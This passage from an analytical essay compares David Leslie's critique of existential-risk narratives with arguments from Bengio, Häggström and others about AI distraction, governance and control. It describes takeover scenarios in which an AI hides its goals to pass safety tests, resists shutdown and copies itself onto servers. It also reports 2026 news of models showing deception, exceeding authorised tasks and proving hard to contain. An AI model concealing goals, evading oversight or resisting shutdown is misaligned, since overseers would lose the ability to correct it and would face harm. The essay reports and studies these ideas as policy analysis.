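A smaller exercise with a different method points to the same conclusion. In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) scored 21 laws, frameworks and similar instruments from 0 to 3 on how well they dealt with 29 kinds of risk. The average was 0.64, and the instruments left economic and societal risks almost entirely unaddressed. The scores are one person's, but they suggest that governments have done little about most AI risks, which makes it harder to argue that one kind of risk used up the effort that another deserved.

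None of these counts shows cause and effect. The fullest attempt to examine the causal claim is a philosophical paper, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), which reconstructs the distraction argument from newspapers, blogs and interviews. In this reconstruction, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. A further premise is that these effects distract from present harms.

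For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Investment in generative AI did grow about eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Executives dominated policy debates in the tobacco and energy industries too, usually by playing risks down. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. One of his objections, which Leslie could also have made, was that the bill overlooked smaller, specialised models, which could be just as disruptive.

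Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported. They concede that some distraction is possible, because present harms and extinction risks can require different remedies. For example, removing biased material from training data may not help prevent an AI takeover, so a developer concerned only about takeover might not do it.

Their examples show that governments kept dealing with present harms. They do not show whether governments would have done more without the extinction warnings, which is the harder question and the one the critics are asking. Risto Uuk may also be partial, since he works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training. Still, people who claim that one thing caused another normally have to provide evidence, and the critics have provided little.

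Britain is the most promising place to look for evidence of such distraction. Cheung found that a perceived threat to humanity changed British policy, which shows that extinction warnings can influence a government. To show distraction, one would also have to find something the government dropped as a result. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study of British AI regulation, the government had decided by 2022 that existing regulators should oversee the uses of AI with a light touch. In 2023 it added the AI Safety Institute and the summit but still did not regulate the development of frontier models. The arrangements for everyday harms seem to have stayed much the same.

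A critic can reply that the alarm of 2023 gave the government a rare chance to pass strong laws, and that it focused on extreme risks rather than present harms. That may be so, but Sunak was arguing against hasty legislation on AI in general. He probably would not have brought in a law against biased software even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

The way regulators think about bias may also lead them to overlook some harms. Cheung (2024), in *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest*, agrees with Leslie that regulators should not sidestep "messier and more mundane" problems, but observes that they usually treat bias as a matter of individual rights and so can miss damage to shared knowledge and social life. The 2024 review describes much the same failure to notice social harm. This failure comes from a habit of legal thought, so it would continue even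 if politicians stopped talking about superintelligence.

### After the Paris summit

Governments more or less stopped talking about extinction risk in 2025, which gives a rough test of the distraction claim. Bareis and Ackerl had argued that the story of catastrophic AI was already shaping policy decisions and creating political "lock-in", which would make it hard for governments to change course later. But the summit series changed course within fifteen months. Whittlestone points out in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* that the "AI Safety Summit" of 2023 had become the "AI Action Summit" by the time it met in Paris in February 2025. There the American vice president, JD Vance, said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety."

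If extinction had been crowding out present harms, those harms should have gained attention once it receded. The Paris statement did cover inclusive and sustainable AI, subjects close to Leslie's own, but Britain and the United States refused to sign it, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025). The G7 moved towards economic growth, and its statement on AI that summer concentrated on prosperity and did not contain the word "safety", as Kraus (2025) noted in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*. In these cases, the attention that extinction lost seems to have gone mostly to business and national advantage.

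The test is rough because much else changed at the same time. Whittlestone lists new governments, other urgent priorities and a stronger sense of competition over AI among the possible causes. Any of these could have reduced attention to present harms just as declining attention to extinction left more room for them.

Britain's safety institute changed in the same way. Days after the Paris summit, Meyer (2025) reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the government had renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would no longer focus on bias, which had been part of its remit in 2023. The institute was to concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. The government did drop an everyday harm while keeping severe risks. But it also kept fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms, and it dropped bias when ministers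 were talking less about extinction than they had at Bletchley.

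## Leslie compared with existential-risk researchers and other critics

Whether warnings of extinction distract people matters much less if the warnings are right. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) treats whether they are right as the core issue. There is a strong case for spending the money on something else if the risk is a "ghost story", as the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker has called it, but persuading people to stop discussing a real risk would be a serious mistake.

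### The case for preparing early

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) makes a short and unusually broad case for taking the risk seriously. A later version appeared in the journal *Science*. Its 24 authors include Stuart Russell, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, and Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the proposal to license private regulators.

They start from the speed of AI progress. In 2019 the language model GPT-2 could not reliably count to ten, and four years later AI systems were writing software. They see no fundamental reason why progress should stop at human level, and think general-purpose systems might outperform people in many critical fields by the end of the 2030s.

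The argument's next step is that companies are trying to build autonomous AI, meaning systems that plan and act in the world, but nobody knows how to make such a system reliably respect complex human values. It may therefore pursue goals its developers never intended. A capable system with the wrong goal could win people's trust, acquire money and copy itself onto servers around the world, as computer worms do, until nobody could switch it off. It could harm people without hating them. The Jakarta Post's *AI arms race risks human extinction, warns top computing expert* (2026) quotes Russell on the possible result: "human civilization being collateral damage in that process".

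Häggström sets out two ideas behind this fear. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any final goal can be combined with any level of intelligence, so a brilliant system could have making paperclips as its only goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals help with nearly every final goal. A system with the paperclip goal will make fewer paperclips if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to resist. It also has a reason to hide its goal until it is strong enough to win, in which case it would pass its safety tests. Häggström admits that this framework is not a mathematical theorem. It describes an agent that pursues one goal consistently, and a trained model may not do so.

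Bengio and colleagues also describe how people could lose control without any AI scheming against them. If AI makes decisions faster and more cheaply than people do, a company that pays staff to check every decision may lose its customers to one that doesn't. Armies and governments face similar pressure. People could end up with little control even if each organisation acted sensibly from its own point of view. Leslie and Perini's account of companies in a hurry is a good match for this scenario.

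Bengio and colleagues write that misinformation and discrimination by algorithms are already evident, and that addressing ongoing harms and emerging risks is "not a question of either/or". Their list of urgent research includes reducing bias. A critic who wants more work on present harms therefore agrees with them that such work is needed, though they may still disagree about how much to spend on present harms and how much on emerging risks.

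### How much evidence is enough?

Domínguez Hernández, Leslie and their co-authors contrast documented harms with speculative risks, which implies that the documented ones deserve more attention from policymakers. One good reason to agree is that if a hiring program rejects qualified women, a regulator can find out why, order a change and check whether it worked, whereas nobody can check a remedy for a harm that has never happened. Almost any precaution also looks worthwhile if the imagined loss is large enough, so officials would find it hard to reject any proposal.

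Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) offer some support for the charge of speculation. They searched two databases of academic journals in September 2024 and reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. They found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims" and little about infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies. Many of the papers tied the loss of control to consciousness, sentience or similar inner states, which outsiders cannot observe. According to one paper, AI would develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality.

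That is a fair criticism of those papers, but the argument in *Managing AI Risks* does not depend on a conscious machine. The review also left out books, blogs and commentaries, although its authors note that these dominate the debate. It therefore shows that the journal literature is weak, but is less useful for judging how strong the best arguments are.

The other side's best reply is that some harms cannot be corrected after they happen. Bengio and colleagues want governments to prepare for the largest risks "well before they materialize". They note that the world took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and that AI may not allow that much time. Martyn Thomas, an emeritus professor of IT, went further in the Science Media Centre's collection of comments on the extinction statement. He asked readers to imagine superintelligent aliens with internet access, and argued that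 it is prudent to treat them as a threat unless we can prove that they could not find a way to eliminate humans.

Thomas's test is too easy to pass, because we cannot prove that most imaginable disasters are impossible. We also have to ask how likely a disaster is and what preparing for it would require. Even so, Leslie's own work supports acting without proof. Under HUDERIA, an organisation assesses likely harm to human rights before it occurs. These assessments can draw on experience with similar systems, which nobody has for superintelligence. The disagreement is therefore about how far beyond experience a forecast can go and still justify action.

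The evidence needed to justify a measure should depend on how burdensome the measure is. Bengio and colleagues want companies to register frontier systems under development and report incidents, and they want the law to protect whistleblowers. These measures impose a fairly light burden and would produce the kind of evidence that sceptics ask for. They also want governments to be ready to halt the development of exceptionally capable systems, and they call on large companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. For measures this burdensome, it matters a great deal whether the chance of catastrophe is one in ten or one in a million, and nobody has a reliable estimate.

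### Does "speculative" still fit?

In 2023 Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that some of the failures they feared, such as a system learning to feign obedience, had appeared "only in theoretical models". By late 2026 developers were finding related problems in their own models. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. The company's safety chief said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

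In November, Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others thought training should stop.

These reports are good evidence that leading developers cannot yet reliably make their most capable models behave as intended. The 2023 argument relied on this premise, which can no longer be called speculative. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is also hard to dismiss as marketing because delaying a product costs money, although a reputation for caution has some commercial value.

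The reports do not settle the rest of the argument. To kill everybody, a model that exceeds its instructions in a test would still have to escape, keep operating while people tried to stop it, and obtain some means of killing on a vast scale. Cristianini's complaint in 2023 that nobody had described a specific path to extinction still has some force. OpenAI also found the fault before release, which optimists can cite as a success for testing, though pessimists will answer that testing misses any fault a model successfully hides.

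Extinction therefore remains speculative, and a permanent loss of control probably does too, but the difficulty of controlling advanced models is no longer speculative. Leslie and his colleagues published their main papers in 2024, before this evidence existed. Since they prefer to focus on documented problems, control failures should now be among the problems they consider. The public had to rely on employees who talked to a journalist to learn about the internal models, which also supports their complaint about power.

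### What both sides want

Leslie agrees most clearly with existential-risk researchers about misuse. At the June 2024 policy forum, he warned that people could use generative AI as a weapon. Queen Mary University of London reported that he called this the "problem of dual use". A dual-use technology serves both peaceful and harmful purposes. A model that helps a chemist find a medicine may also help someone else make a poison, and the developer cannot easily remove one ability without damaging the other. Bengio and colleagues also warn of large-scale criminal and terrorist uses, and they want regulators to test whether models could make dangerous pathogens widely accessible.

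Both sides also distrust voluntary commitments. Leslie and colleagues thought the voluntary codes of 2023 fell far short of the problem. Bengio and colleagues ask companies to commit to specific safety measures if they find specific dangerous abilities, but only until regulation is ready, and under independent scrutiny. They want the law to require companies to show that risks are acceptably low. They also warn that AI "in the hands of a few powerful actors" could entrench global inequality or allow pervasive surveillance.

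Leslie differs from Bengio and colleagues on small systems. Bengio's group wants regulators to focus their most urgent scrutiny on frontier models and to spare "small and predictable AI models" undue bureaucracy. Leslie's impact assessments are meant partly for such models, which can be predictable and still unfair. A government could regulate frontier models for what they can do and smaller ones for how people use them, but it would need to fund both kinds of work.

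They also differ about ownership. Bengio and colleagues would license, inspect and sometimes stop the companies that build frontier AI, but they do not propose to change who owns it or who decides what it is for. Leslie and colleagues would reopen both questions by treating AI as a public utility. Strict licensing may be enough if the main danger is an accident, but if it is also wrong for a few people to direct a technology that everyone lives with, making privately owned AI safe would not fix that.

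### Other critics

Critics of existential-risk narratives, including Leslie, are often grouped together, but some think extinction is implausible, some think the subject is a distraction, and some think that talk of it serves the AI industry. A critic can hold any one of these views without the others.

Aitken, who co-wrote the 2024 literature review with Leslie, holds all three views. She called the warnings a distraction technique, and she told the Science Media Centre that the story of superintelligent AI is "nonetheless false", because AI systems are computer programs "that do what they are programmed to do". In the same collection, the roboticist Noel Sharkey said that there was no existential threat "or any evidence for one".

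Aitken's reason was weak even in 2023. Developers train a language model on examples rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, and abilities appear that nobody explicitly programmed. A model that fails its developer's alignment tests is not doing everything its developer wants. Aitken's further point, that society should hold people and companies accountable for AI, still holds, because we hold a factory owner responsible for an explosion even if the owner did not intend it.

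The philosopher Carissa Véliz made a more limited claim in the same collection. She worried that the emphasis on extinction distracts from issues some chief executives would rather not face, such as the erosion of democracy. She found it "much more likely" that unreliable AI would do serious harm than that a very intelligent system would wipe us out. Someone can agree with her and still want some people to work on preventing extinction, because it would be so much worse.

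The AI Now Institute treats artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a mythology that makes the industry's present course look inevitable. It notes that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI financially, as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. It also cites a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76 per cent of whom thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey is weaker evidence against danger than it first appears, because researchers may find better methods and a system could be dangerous without matching people at everything. The institute also described the models of the time as shallow, a judgement that later progress has made hard to defend.

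The institute's claim about who benefits is more persuasive. Warnings that a product might end the world make it sound powerful, which can attract customers and investors. They also reinforce the idea of an arms race in which the United States must stay ahead of China. The institute also says that talk of existential risk has reduced the policy debate to a choice between speeding up and slowing down. *Managing AI Risks* is a counterexample, since most of its proposals, such as legal liability and incident reporting, fall between the two.

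Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, have the most sweeping theory. They describe five "decoys", which are topics that draw critics' attention away from the networks of money and power behind AI:

- what AI really is
- whether its progress is inevitable
- how it will disrupt work
- whether it is safe
- how to regulate it

Some decoys are deliberate, but well-meaning critics create others. In the case of safety, the argument is that companies invoke existential risk to present themselves as best placed to prevent it, and then keep building AI.

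This theory supports Leslie's emphasis on power, but its criticism also applies to some of his own work. Vertesi and colleagues count whether foundation models are biased among the technical details that distract critics. They also argue that consulting affected communities draws more people into a project without changing its main decisions. HUDERIA relies on such consultation. Leslie and colleagues could answer that they want communities to set the agenda for AI and not just comment on it, which would change those decisions. This defence is stronger for the public utility than for an impact assessment such as HUDERIA.

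The theory is also hard to test. If the industry benefits both from support for AI and from criticism of AI's safety, bias or regulation, it is unclear what evidence could count against the theory. OpenAI's chief executive did ask Congress to introduce licensing in 2023, and an established company may well gain from rules that burden newcomers. But showing that a particular rule is a decoy would require examining who gains from it and whether it reduces harm.

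Other critics start from the companies' warnings instead of dismissing them. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *Expert Comment*, argue that companies are warning of existential risks from technology that the public funds and fuels, so the public should demand more than promises of economic growth. This argument does not depend on whether the warnings are true, because the public is either being misled by exaggerated warnings or bearing a risk it never agreed to.

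Leslie's 2024 papers put him closest to the critics who talk about distraction and control. He and his co-authors call extreme risks speculative, which is milder than calling them false. Leslie may privately be more sceptical, given his review of Russell's book, but Aitken's stronger words are not evidence of that, because people who write a literature review together may disagree on other matters.

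### More than two camps

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who spent a year working on safety at OpenAI, joked in 2022 that AI ethics and AI safety were like the rival Judean liberation fronts in a Monty Python film. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe as a caricature the usual picture, in which ethicists care about bias and other present harms while safety researchers care about machines that escape control. They also find the labels misleading, because bias is hardly a "short-term" problem if it will last for decades, and an arrest caused by a faulty algorithm is a safety problem for the person arrested.

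They do find real differences. Safety researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build agents they can't control, while ethicists tend to think this very unlikely in the foreseeable future. The two groups also have different values. Safety research mostly aims to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, whereas ethics research prioritizes those who already carry the heaviest burdens. Better evidence about AI would therefore settle only part of the dispute, because two people could agree on the probability of extinction and still disagree about what to fund.

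People who fear uncontrollable AI disagree on many other questions, including open-source models and whether companies exploit the fear. Bristow and colleagues think that well-meaning researchers can accidentally promote corporate interests when they discuss existential risk. They report that some ethicists would find cooperation easier if safety researchers admitted this. Safety researchers can do so without giving up any part of the argument about control.

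Häggström adds the accelerationists, who fear that regulation will delay the benefits of AI. He regards ethics and safety as natural allies against them, since both want developers to proceed with caution. He also argues that the hostility between the two is lopsided, because calls for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from ethicists. He bases this claim on his reading of the literature, not a count, and says that his own sympathies are with the safety side. He is less fair when he says that ethicists rarely explain why they dismiss existential risk and then looks for psychological causes for their dismissal. Leslie's argument about control does not require him to dismiss the risk.

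An alliance between the two groups could support liability, incident reporting and independent testing, but it might split over expensive licences. These could protect the largest companies from competition and so worsen the concentration of power that Leslie opposes.

Adding a third group helps, but three groups still don't cover everyone. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare one text each from a safety organisation, an accelerationist investor and a critical research institute. They argue that each outlook narrows the choices governments consider, and that some critical scholars think AI's harms are too deeply rooted for reform to help. Leslie shares those scholars' concern with inequality, but he writes workbooks for civil servants, so he evidently thinks reform can work.

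His later work seems to continue in the same direction. Queen Mary University of London's *Publications* lists *Towards a sociotechnical ecology of artificial intelligence* (2025), which he wrote with Domínguez Hernández, Perini and three others. The subtitle refers to power, accountability and governance in a global context. His position on extreme risks is best dated to the June 2024 forum, more than two years before OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra.
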